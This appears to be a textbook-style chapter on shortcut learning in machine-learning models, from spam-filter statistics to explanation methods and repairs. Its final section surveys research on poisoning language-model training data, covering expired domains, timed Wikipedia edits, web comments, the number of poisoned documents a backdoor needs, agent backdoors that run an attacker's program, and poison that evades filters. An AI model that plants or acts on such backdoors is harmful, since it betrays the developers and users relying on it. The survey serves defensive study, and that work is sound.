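When $r$ is two thirds, the share is 75%, as for "parcel". Collecting four times as many messages in the same way leaves the share at 75% but doubles z to 20. With 62,500 messages containing a word, a spam share of 51% would pass the threshold of 5. The company therefore needs a minimum strength as well as a significance test, and someone has to read the list. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), a study of UK employment cases, examined 5,000 three-word phrases and flagged 200 that revealed the outcome, such as "sought to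 amend". Experts then reviewed the phrases without seeing the outcomes.

#### Shortcuts made of several parts

Two features can together predict the label even when neither does alone. Suppose messages with exactly one of two footers are always spam, messages with both or neither never are, and all four combinations are equally common. Each footer then has a spam share of 50% and a z of 0, but a filter that checks both is always right.

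Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a version of SNLI with a shortcut by adding one code word to each sentence of a pair. The two code words together determined the label, so a model given both sentences could label every pair correctly from those words alone. A model trained only on the code word in one sentence couldn't do better than chance.

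They found a milder form in the real data. A model that saw only the second sentence was right on 70.1% of SNLI. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, so one word was enough to solve 15% of the pairs that had seemed free of shortcuts. For example, the model learned to label a sentence about a crying child false if the first sentence ends in "camera", because people in the training captions smile at cameras. It made this sensible guess about photographs without seeing the rest of the caption.

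Testing every pair of words would catch some of these cases, but 28,000 words form about 392 million pairs. Correcting for that many tests would hide all but the strongest connections, and the tests would still miss shortcuts made of three words. A company can therefore use these methods to find flaws in its data, but not to certify that there are none.

#### Connections that the model never uses

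Gururangan and colleagues concluded from the gap between easy and hard pairs that full models rely heavily on shortcuts. But the hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested the reliance on shortcuts more directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took pairs that a partial-input model had labelled correctly and edited the part that model hadn't seen so that the correct label changed. Models trained on full pairs could still follow the edited part, even when the unchanged part pointed strongly to the old label.

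*When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) reports a similar result for machine-generated data used to train language models. A classifier found a real statistical flaw in the data, but the flaw didn't measurably change how much the trained models relied on shortcuts. Such flaws can still matter, since the voice-spoofing detector got much worse without the silence. A strong statistical connection is therefore a reason for the company to test its trained model, though the test may find nothing wrong.

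### Repairing the data

Deleting the examples that contain a shortcut can create a new one. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a company removes every contradiction that contains "no", the remaining pairs with that word have other labels, so the word becomes a clue to those labels. Balancing the labels is usually better. For "parcel", the company could collect 200 more honest messages that contain the word, which would bring its spam share to 50%. Nobody can do this for every word, and *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) warns that too much balancing removes useful information while too little leaves shortcuts in the data.

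Another option is to make small edits to existing examples and label the new versions. Gardner and colleagues calculate that this works best if about half of the edits change the label. In a set of yes-or-no questions, edits that involved a typical word changed the answer 43% of the time, and almost all words in the edited questions were no more strongly connected to either answer than chance would produce. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the connections between words and labels were about as strong as before. The calculation assumes that edits to different words are independent, which real edits are not, so Gardner and colleagues treat one half only as a guideline.

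*PaMIR* (2026), a benchmark built from public data on loan defaults, runs automatic checks whenever someone changes its collection of data sets. One check looks for categories in which almost every borrower defaulted, which suggests that a simple rule produced the label. The audit behind these checks accepted 19 data sets and rejected seven, two of them because a single feature revealed the label.

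The messaging company could run similar checks before each weekly retraining and compare the results with the previous week's. In the merchant's attack, 100 messages raise the z of the rival shop's name from about −3.6, a sign of honest mail, to about +7.6. Staff couldn't tell from z alone whether this was an attack on the shop or an ordinary scam using its name, but they would know which 100 messages to read before the filter learns from them.

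## Testing whether the trained model relies on a shortcut

A word that predicts the label in the training data does no harm if the trained model ignores it, and models do ignore some very strong correlations. Murali, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Early Training Dynamics*, trained networks on pairs of small pictures, one above the other. The label described the lower picture, but in training the upper one also predicted it perfectly. In one collection, the upper picture was a handwritten digit and the lower one a coat or a dress. Blanking out the digit cut accuracy from almost 100% to 51%, about what guessing would give, so the network had learned to use the digit. In another, the upper picture was a photograph of a plane or a car, which is harder to recognise than clothing. Blanking it out left accuracy at 99%.

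The upper picture was equally informative in both collections, so its correlation with the label couldn't have shown which network had a problem.

### Removing one word

The word "parcel" looked suspicious because 300 of the 400 messages that contain it are spam. The messaging company runs its trained filter on the 5,000 genuine messages. The filter wrongly flags 40 of the 100 that contain "parcel" (40%) and 245 of the 4,900 that don't (5%). A difference this large would almost never occur by chance. If the filter has memorised some of its training messages, the comparison may understate the problem.

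The word still may not be the cause. Genuine messages about parcels often contain tracking links and requests for payment, and the filter may be reacting to those. A counterfactual edit can separate the two explanations. The company changes "Your parcel arrives on Tuesday" to "Your order arrives on Tuesday", leaves everything else alone, and runs both versions. For $n$ such pairs, the average effect is

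$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[p(\text{spam} \mid x_i') - p(\text{spam} \mid x_i)\big]$$

where $x_i$ is the original message and $x_i'$ is the edited one. Suppose the average spam probability falls from 45% to 33%, so that $\Delta$ is −12 percentage points, and the filter now flags 26 of the 100 messages. The word then accounts for 14 of the 35 points between the two groups. Links and other things that tend to accompany the word probably account for the rest.

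The replacement word may have its own connection to spam, so the company should try several. The company also needs a control, because any edit can shift the output a little. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) tested a program that edits pictures to look for shortcuts. When the program compared its edits with trivial changes to the pixels, it wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 harmless edits. When it compared them with harmless edits of the same kind, such as swapping one background for a similar one, it confirmed none. For "parcel", a suitable control would be to replace another noun in the same message.

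Removing a word shows why the filter made its existing mistakes. An attacker would add the word instead, so the company should also insert it into genuine messages and count how many the filter then blocks. *DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024) uses a related test that keeps a phrase and replaces the text around it. If a model classifies every review containing "because he's" as negative, regardless of the surrounding text, the phrase is a shortcut. The method found every shortcut that the researchers had planted in MultiRC, a collection of reading questions.

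Edits can also test models that process pictures and text together. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (*Which Modality Decides?*, 2026) make small changes to both until the prediction changes, then calculate how much each contributed. This needs only the model's scores, not its weights. They trained a model on chest X-rays and reports in which a hospital marker on 6% of the studies indicated an abnormal result. Their method perfectly separated the predictions that relied on the marker from the others. But it looks for predictions with an unusual balance between picture and text, so it could miss a shortcut that affects most inputs.

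### UNMASK, from suspicion to repair

*UNMASK*, whose statistical checks appeared earlier, automates the whole process for text. First, a language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the two sentences share more than two words". It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false, so later stages can apply it to any text. The model proposed 625 patterns for MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset described earlier.

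The second stage repairs faulty programs and merges duplicates, which left 172 patterns. Significance tests and a ranking then reduced these to ten.

The third stage tests the trained model. It first makes the same comparison as the one between 40% and 5%, which all ten patterns passed. GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The program checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. A pattern passes this second test if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 points and the drop is statistically significant.

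The test confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT, a small language model from 2018, and six on RoBERTa, a later model with the same basic design. Removing shared words had the largest effect, lowering the probability of "implied" by 11 to 15 points. Three patterns involving words such as "no" and "never" affected BERT but not RoBERTa, although both models had learned from the same data.

The pattern with the strongest statistical link to a label failed the test on both models. The researchers conclude that a model doesn't necessarily use a pattern that correlates strongly with a label. But removing this pattern still lowered the label's probability by 7.4 points on average. The pattern occurred in only 1% of the contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples.

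On two collections of film reviews, the same procedure confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test, and the average effects were below one point. All the patterns were lists of words such as "bad" and "worst". The edits kept each review's sentiment, so other words still indicated the right answer. The result shows that the model didn't depend on the listed words in ordinary reviews, but not what would happen if someone added "worst" to a favourable one.

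*UNMASK* also can't show whether a model *should* use a pattern. On a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless, the pattern with the largest effect was derogatory words such as "idiot", which many people would consider part of what makes a comment toxic. The worrying patterns were words for religious, ethnic and sexual groups, whose removal lowered the estimated probability of toxicity by more than 40 percentage points. A filter that relies on these words blocks people for mentioning who they are. The figures are upper limits, because the edits often removed several patterns at once.

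The fourth stage uses the confirmed patterns to retrain the model. The best method for sentence pairs gave more weight to examples that contradicted the patterns. It also trained a small model on the patterns alone, so that the main model had less to gain from learning them. This raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, a test in which words shared by the two sentences are a misleading clue, from 52.4% to 65.0%. The original accuracy was close to guessing, so the retrained model was still far from good. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained 4.1 points.

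The procedure can find only shortcuts that fit into a short program. A filter that relied on a message's general tone would pass.

### Sorting heatmaps into groups

A company may not know which part of a picture to edit, and a heatmap of the parts the model used can suggest where to look. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) makes such heatmaps by dividing the model's entire score among the pixels.

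One study compared two models that recognised horses about equally well in a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One model was a neural network, and its heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. The other was an older kind of classifier, and its heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed the tag since the collection's release in 2007.

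The researchers then confirmed the shortcut by editing images. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the older model's "horse" score but hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse".

People can't inspect thousands of heatmaps one by one, so the researchers wrote SpRAy, a program that groups similar heatmaps so that a person has to look at only a few from each group. It found four ways the older model recognised horses. One group of heatmaps highlighted horses and riders, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

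SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network that people had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories. The network only took square pictures, so the software filled in the edges. In pictures of planes, the filling was usually a strip of plain blue sky, and the network had learned to treat that strip as a sign of a plane. Filling the edges differently changed the network's answers.

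Heatmap grouping has exposed a similar flaw in a widely used public model. According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), many ImageNet pictures of cartons have Chinese watermarks across the middle, and the model uses the watermark to recognise cartons. Anyone can add a watermark to a picture, so this shortcut would be easy to exploit.

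### How often explanations mislead

These successes don't show how many shortcuts heatmaps miss. To measure that, researchers plant a shortcut, confirm that the model uses it, and check whether the explanation reveals it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with X-rays of hands and knees and with pictures of dogs, planting a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one category.

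Heatmaps usually highlighted the tag and the stripes in pictures that contained them, but they didn't reliably reveal the blur. On pictures without the tag or stripes, the heatmaps gave little sign that anything was wrong with the model, so someone who didn't already suspect the shortcut could easily miss it. The heatmaps also highlighted the tag for models that didn't use it.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median answers for models that relied on a planted shortcut.

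| What people saw | Not warned about shortcuts | Warned about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| The most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more doubtful, but the only people who clearly rejected the faulty models were those who had been warned and saw concept scores. With a warning, people who saw heatmaps gave sound models a median rating of 4 and faulty ones a 3. Those who saw influential training pictures gave both kinds a 3, so the pictures hadn't helped them tell the difference. *Explainer Divergence Scores* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

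Concept scores can also fail. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained models to rely more and more on a planted shortcut, which should have lowered the scores for real concepts, but on celebrity portraits, one method's scores rose sharply when the model had almost stopped using those concepts.

Methods for finding the words a text model relies on differ greatly in accuracy. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022) describes a test in which the order of two invented words determined a film review's label. The researchers trained BERT on these reviews and used four methods to rank the words by importance to the model. The invented words made up all of the top-ranked words for the best method, and 78%, 71% and 31% for the other three. The best method, one of the simplest, measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word's internal representation. All the methods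 easily found shortcuts that consisted of a single word. A method that works on one model may still fail on another.

Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025) tested a similar measure on sensor readings and other sequences of numbers in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*. They added a spike to every training example of one class. In one collection of recorded movements, this reduced accuracy on normal test data from 90% to 49%. The measure identified the affected class in 19 of 24 collections and raised no alarm on the 24 original versions. The highest score on an original version was 0.146, just below the cut-off of 0.15, so a slightly lower cut-off would have produced a false alarm.

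A person reading a heatmap also has to be able to see the shortcut. Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, point out that models can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray or brain scan even when people can't. A company should therefore use heatmaps to decide which feature to test, then edit the inputs to find out whether the model relies on it.

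### Holding out whole sources

A company that doesn't know which feature to suspect can test the model on data from a source not used in training. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) does this for security filters meant to recognise malicious prompts. Fomin combined 18 data sets containing about 105,000 prompts and trained simple classifiers on the internal states of a language model.

When each data set contributed examples to both training and testing, as is usual, the main classifier had an AUC of 0.996, which is almost perfect. Fomin then trained it on all data sets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each data set. The AUC fell to 0.912. With three other language models, it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. Accuracy on one collection of office e-mails fell from 99.2% to 82.6%, so the filter would have blocked about one in six harmless messages.

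Another classifier identified which data set a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Six of the data sets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a model could label those prompts correctly just by recognising their source. However, the gap was even larger (12.5 points) on most of the data sets that contained both kinds, so single-label data sets can't fully explain it.

Fomin also examined the 50 features with the largest weights in a version of the classifier built on more readable features. For feature $j$, let $w_j$ be its weight in the full classifier and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight after training without data set $i$. The share of the weight that survives in the worst case is

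$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.3 when one data set is missing, $r_j$ is 0.15. Fomin counted features with $r_j$ below 0.5 as shortcuts, which gave 14 of the 50, or 28%. This figure depends heavily on the cut-off, and would be 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

Removing all 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because the model relied on other features instead. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Some of the gap may reflect unfamiliar kinds of attack in the held-out data set. The results more firmly show that a high score on familiar sources is weak evidence of good performance on new ones.

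The messaging company could hold out one mailbox, region or business customer at a time and test the filter on it. The worst result would give a better idea of how the filter will work for the next customer. It wouldn't predict how well an attacker would do, because an attacker chooses messages after studying the filter.

### Length and style in preference data

Chatbots can pick up shortcuts from people's preferences. A *reward model* learns to score answers from pairs in which someone has marked the better one, and those scores then guide the chatbot's training. The reward model usually turns the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ of two answers into a probability that people prefer the first:

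$$p(\text{first preferred}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Suppose a company pads a correct answer with empty sentences and the reward model's score rises from 1.2 to 1.7. The model's estimated chance that people prefer the padded version is then $\sigma(1.7 - 1.2) \approx 0.62$, or 62%, where $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, as before. The padding adds nothing new, but a chatbot trained on these scores will learn to pad its answers for everyone.

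*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) examines five such biases: towards length, paragraph breaks, words repeated from the question, exclamation marks and bold type. *SteerRM* (2026) cites tests that control for style, in which many reward models did little better than guessing on the hard cases. Flattery needs a separate test, such as the one in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), which adds an opening that agrees with the user to some of the better and some of the worse answers, then checks whether the reward model still picks the better one.

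*UNMASK* searched for the same kind of problem in RewardBench2, a public collection for testing reward models. Headings helped predict which answer people had preferred in the questions about facts, and a teacherly opening helped predict it in the mathematics questions. In the questions about staying on topic, length and formatting mostly predicted rejection, so longer answers aren't always preferred. Apologetic refusals predicted the verdict perfectly in the safety questions, but refusing may well have been the right response. *UNMASK* didn't test any reward model on these patterns, so they are only possible shortcuts.

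*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) proposes repairing the reward model with extra training pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to one question, attached to an unrelated question and labeled a tie. Because neither answer addresses the new question, the reward model learns not to reward bullet points unless the content is relevant.

### Repairs

#### Rebalancing

The company could collect more genuine messages about parcels, as described earlier, or give the existing 100 three times the weight in training so that they balance the 300 spam messages with the word. The drawback of the extra weight is that it also triples the influence of any messages that an attacker has managed to get into the group of 100.

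Training on edited examples is another way to rebalance, but it requires very accurate edits. Alavi trained a model to recognise birds while changing the backgrounds, so that the background no longer predicted the species. Some of the pictures also had a misleading watermark. When 5% of the edits accidentally replaced the bird with one from the other class, accuracy on the hardest group of pictures fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. In *UNMASK*, 6 of 100 audited edits had changed the correct label, which may be accurate enough for testing a model but perhaps not for training one.

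#### Removing features

Deleting "parcel" from every message stops the filter from using that word, but the filter may then rely on "delivery" or "tracking number". A company can also remove features inside the model. *Mark My Words* (2023) found that leaving out the features most sensitive to watermarks made image models rely less on watermarks, with little loss of performance. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) traced a film-review shortcut to particular attention heads, the parts of a language model that combine information from different words. These heads pushed the model towards a verdict as soon as it reached an actor's name, and the researchers could switch them off. Fomin's result suggests that other features can take over after a removal like this.

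Regularization, which penalizes complicated rules during training, is not a dependable substitute for testing. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) found that a common version, which favours rules with few features, can put all the weight on the shortcut. One shortcut may replace two proper features, which makes the rule simpler.

#### Retraining the last layer

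The last layer of a neural network turns the features computed by earlier layers into an answer. A company can retrain only this layer on balanced data and leave the earlier layers unchanged. For "parcel", it would use equal numbers of messages from four groups: spam with the word, spam without it, genuine messages with it, and genuine messages without it. It has only 100 genuine messages with the word, so the balanced set would contain 400 messages, and retraining would be quick.

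Retraining only the last layer works if the earlier layers already recognise the proper features. Alavi's bird model was first trained on a large collection of photographs, and retraining its last layer raised accuracy on the hardest group from 66.5% to 95.7%. Retraining the whole network gave 98.2%. Another network was trained to tell cats from dogs using only pictures with planted shortcuts. Retraining its last layer gave 19% accuracy on the hardest group, compared with 71% from retraining the whole network, because the earlier layers had never learned to recognise the animals well.

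*UNMASK* reported similarly mixed results. On the toxic comments, retraining the last layer was the best repair and raised BERT's accuracy on the hardest group from 59.0% to 71.8%. In earlier work, a version that used human-labelled groups had reached 70.1%. On sentence pairs, the same repair lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without making it more robust.

### Checking what a repair has changed

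Stopping a model from relying on one shortcut can make it do worse on inputs where another shortcut misleads it. Li and colleagues called this the Whac-a-Mole effect in 2023, and Alavi explains it by treating the model's decision as a sum of points. Suppose a genuine message gets 1 point for its content, 1 point if it has the footer or −1 if it doesn't, and −1.5 points if it contains the word "parcel". A message passes if its total is above zero. A genuine message with both the footer and the word "parcel" scores 0.5 and passes, but if the model stops counting the footer, the same message scores −0.5 and fails.

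| Genuine message about a parcel | Before the repair | After the filter stops using the footer |
|---|---|---|
| With the footer | 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, passes | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, blocked |
| Without the footer | 1 − 1 − 1.5 = −1.5, blocked | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, blocked |

The filter relies on "parcel" exactly as much as before, but the footer no longer offsets it. The lowest total has improved, but customers' messages that used to arrive are now blocked. Once the company also repairs "parcel", both messages pass.

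Alavi found the same pattern in the bird pictures. Repairing the background shortcut lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Repairing the watermark shortcut instead lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Accuracy on the hardest group rose in both cases. The loss was much larger in a test with eight planted shortcuts. Repairing four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading.

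The company should therefore repeat its edits for every suspected feature before and after a repair. If the effect of "parcel" shrinks from −12 points to −1 while the effect of "delivery" grows, the filter has switched from one word to the other. The company should compare probabilities as well as decisions, because when a model has several shortcuts, changing one may not alter its answer if the others outweigh it. In Alavi's test with eight shortcuts, a search that counted only changed answers found nothing in three of five runs, while one that measured changes in the score found all eight.

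The company should also report accuracy for every combination of features, though some of these groups will soon be very small. If 80 of 100 genuine parcel messages have the footer, only 20 don't, and one message changes that group's accuracy by 5 percentage points. The company can add messages to the smaller group by removing the footer from the others.

A test should report false alarms and missed cases separately, because an average can hide a trade-off between them. On the toxic comments, *UNMASK* compared a repair based on its own patterns with one based on a simple list of suspicious words. The model repaired with *UNMASK*'s patterns raised fewer false alarms on harmless comments that mentioned any of eight groups of people, but it missed more of the toxic comments about each group.

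A repaired filter may pass all these tests and still rely on a shortcut that nobody has listed. Steinmann and colleagues note that the usual tests confirm only that a model avoids known shortcuts, not that it uses the right features. Before releasing the repaired filter, the company should also test it on mail from a source not used in the training, the search for shortcuts or the repair.

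## Poisoned training data from public sources

Mail from a new source can expose a shortcut, but outside data can also introduce one that somebody planted. Developers of large language models are especially vulnerable because they collect most of their text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in billions or trillions of tokens of this text. Later stages, together called *post-training*, use much smaller collections to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker with no access to the developer can still add to the pretraining data by publishing text that the developer will collect.

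### Routes into a training set

#### Expired domains

Many large image collections are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that some of the addresses were on expired domains. Anyone can buy such a domain and put different pictures at the old addresses. An attacker can't change the captions, but can choose addresses whose captions suit the attack.

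An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million pictures, for $60. That share is about 40,000 pictures, far more than an attack needs. Researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy and trained a model on it. The model gave a chosen image the attacker's label in 60% of trials. Attacks intended to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe worked more than 90% of the time.

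The researchers also bought six expired domains from each of ten lists and recorded who requested the missing pictures. They counted over 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They found no past attacks in the two collections they checked. The one domain that fitted the pattern of an attack belonged to a speculator who used it to show advertisements.

#### Wikipedia and comment sections

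Editors usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes. But developers train on copies that Wikipedia makes twice a month, and each copy keeps whatever was on a page when that page was copied. The copying program goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can usually predict to within about half an hour when it will reach a given article. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could get into the copies of 6.5% of English articles. In other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

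Wikipedia is only a small part of what a modern model reads. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at comment sections across the web instead. They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use. They then replaced real comments with poisoned ones in saved copies of the pages. The text survived conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed one developer's published filters for language and quality. The chance that a random page carries the poison into the training set is therefore

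$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%$$

According to the paper, this is about twice Wikipedia's share of a recent training collection. An attacker would have to comment on every page that has a comment section to reach it, so a smaller attack is more realistic. Someone who posted only on pages with comments would need about 6,300 comments to get 250 poisoned pages into the training set, if the sites accepted all of them. Many sites would block automated comments, and other developers may filter more strictly.

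### How many documents an attack needs

The figure of 250 comes from an experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). The paper tested whether an attacker must control a certain share of the training data, as researchers had usually assumed. That would make larger models safer, because they are trained on more text. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. In the main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

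The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. This behaviour is harmless and easy to measure before any post-training.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

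This is probably because no clean document contains an invented trigger, so adding more clean text does little to outweigh the poison. The word "invoice" was easy to poison in a small firm's spam filter for the same reason. The researchers also saw this pattern when they *fine-tuned* finished models, or trained them further on a smaller collection. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to a backdoor that stopped a model from refusing requests.

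For some kinds of poison, the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the size of the dataset. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used poison without a trigger to make models favour a subject such as Catholicism. 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000, so the share mattered. This fits the same explanation, because honest examples also influence a model's general preferences.

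Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training, which every commercial chatbot goes through. They also tried only simple behaviours, and in one experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The study therefore doesn't show that 250 web pages are enough to corrupt a finished product.

### Whether a backdoor survives later training

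In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues followed a more dangerous backdoor from pretraining through agent training. It was meant to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used clean data to train each model as an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer.

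They compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which would appear in that company's normal work. The table shows how often the finished agent issued the attacker's command.

| Model size | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
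| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In these figures, a request counts as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, so the risk from a single attempt is lower. Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts and did as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tasks, so a normal test of their abilities would not have revealed the poisoning.

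Here, a share of 0.1% is roughly half a million documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of requests, though the researchers ran this test only once. They didn't test the more dangerous version, the file-path trigger, with fewer documents, so the amount of poison it needs is unknown.

Other backdoors have not survived post-training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor, planted during fine-tuning, that made models comply with harmful requests. Preference training on clean pairs of better and worse answers then disabled it. Hu and colleagues used preferences from the same public collection, but their file-path backdoor hardly changed, going from 92.0% to 91.3%. The collection teaches models to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes the first backdoor but has little to do with typing commands. Post-training probably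 removes a backdoor only if the training covers the behaviour that the backdoor changes.

Graf and colleagues got a similar result in the comment experiment, where they trained models on text that praised one brand over its rival. At the highest dose of this text, the largest model (1.3 billion weights) chose the favoured brand 19 percentage points more often after pretraining, but only 2.6 points more often after fine-tuning. Larger models kept less of the effect, whereas in the study by Hu and colleagues they kept more. Fine-tuning changes ordinary answers, including those that a brand preference influences, but a backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears.

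### Benchmarks as a lure

An attacker can also publish a poisoned dataset and give developers a reason to use it. Developers compare models on public tests called *benchmarks*, and often look for training data that will raise their scores. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called *BenchDoor*, in which most of the dataset's examples teach the task and 2 to 10% plant a backdoor.

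The researchers fine-tuned two models, with 3 and 4 billion weights, on general knowledge questions, the sentiment of tweets, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. In the tweet task, the trigger was any mention of AI, which made the model label the tweet negative. Across 30 combinations of task, model and scenario, the benchmark score always rose, and the backdoor worked on 82 to 100% of new inputs that contained the trigger.

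The most convincing results come from the six combinations in which the benchmark was clean and the developer trained on separate data. Scores there rose by 2.3 to 37.3 points, and the backdoor worked at least 91.7% of the time. In the other 24, the developer trained on the test questions or rewritten versions of them, or the attacker put the same clue in the training and test data, so the rise in scores is unsurprising.

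Some developers have a language model rewrite examples before training on them. In these tests, rewriting removed nearly all triggers made of rare or invisible characters but kept those that were part of the topic or the answer format. With preference training instead of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor worked at most 30% of the time. The researchers ran each combination once and didn't measure whether a higher score would persuade anyone to adopt the data, which may also depend on who published it.

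### Whether a search for shortcuts finds planted ones

A planted trigger is a shortcut that someone made on purpose, so the statistics described earlier should be able to find it. Suppose an attacker puts an invented word in $n$ spam messages and gets all of them into the messaging company's training set with the label "legitimate". Half of all messages are legitimate, so the word's z-statistic is

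$$z = \frac{1 - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}} = \sqrt{n}$$

With 2,000 such messages, $z$ is about 45, which is easy to detect. With 100 it is 10, and with 20 it is 4.5, just below the earlier threshold of 5.

He, Xu and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023), using four text collections and three kinds of trigger: rare words, a fixed sentence and an unusual sentence structure. Removing every example that contained a word with an extreme $z$ caught at least 98.8% of the poisoned examples in 11 of 12 tests and 74% in the other. It also removed up to 26.5% of the clean examples. In these tests, 20% of the training data was poisoned, so the triggers left a very large statistical trace. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the method works against an attacker who needs only a few examples.

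Mislabelled examples also look wrong to anyone who reads them. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes *clean-label* attacks, which alter the inputs and leave the labels correct. If the attacker adds the same word to many correctly labelled messages, the word still stands out statistically, as the rival shop's name did in the merchant's attack. But some clean-label attacks alter examples so that the model's internal representation of them resembles its representation of a chosen target. Those examples need not share any word or mark, so counting single features can miss them.

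*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) points out that this kind of filter works only for classification, because it needs labels. The web pages used to train a chatbot have no labels, so the filter may have nothing to count.

#### Poison that looks ordinary

*Phantom Transfer* shows that filters can miss nearly all the poisoned examples in a dataset. Draganov and colleagues told one model to love a subject, such as Ronald Reagan, and collected its short answers to everyday requests. They deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the subject, but other models trained on the rest still picked up the preference. A filter based on word frequencies and a language model given an exact description of the attack each caught less than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the rate at which such filters flag clean ones.

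The researchers also had another model rewrite every answer. They call the benefit marginal, but it varied a lot. The share of answers in which GPT-4.1 mini named Reagan as its favourite fell from 78% to 24%, while the rate for the United Kingdom rose.

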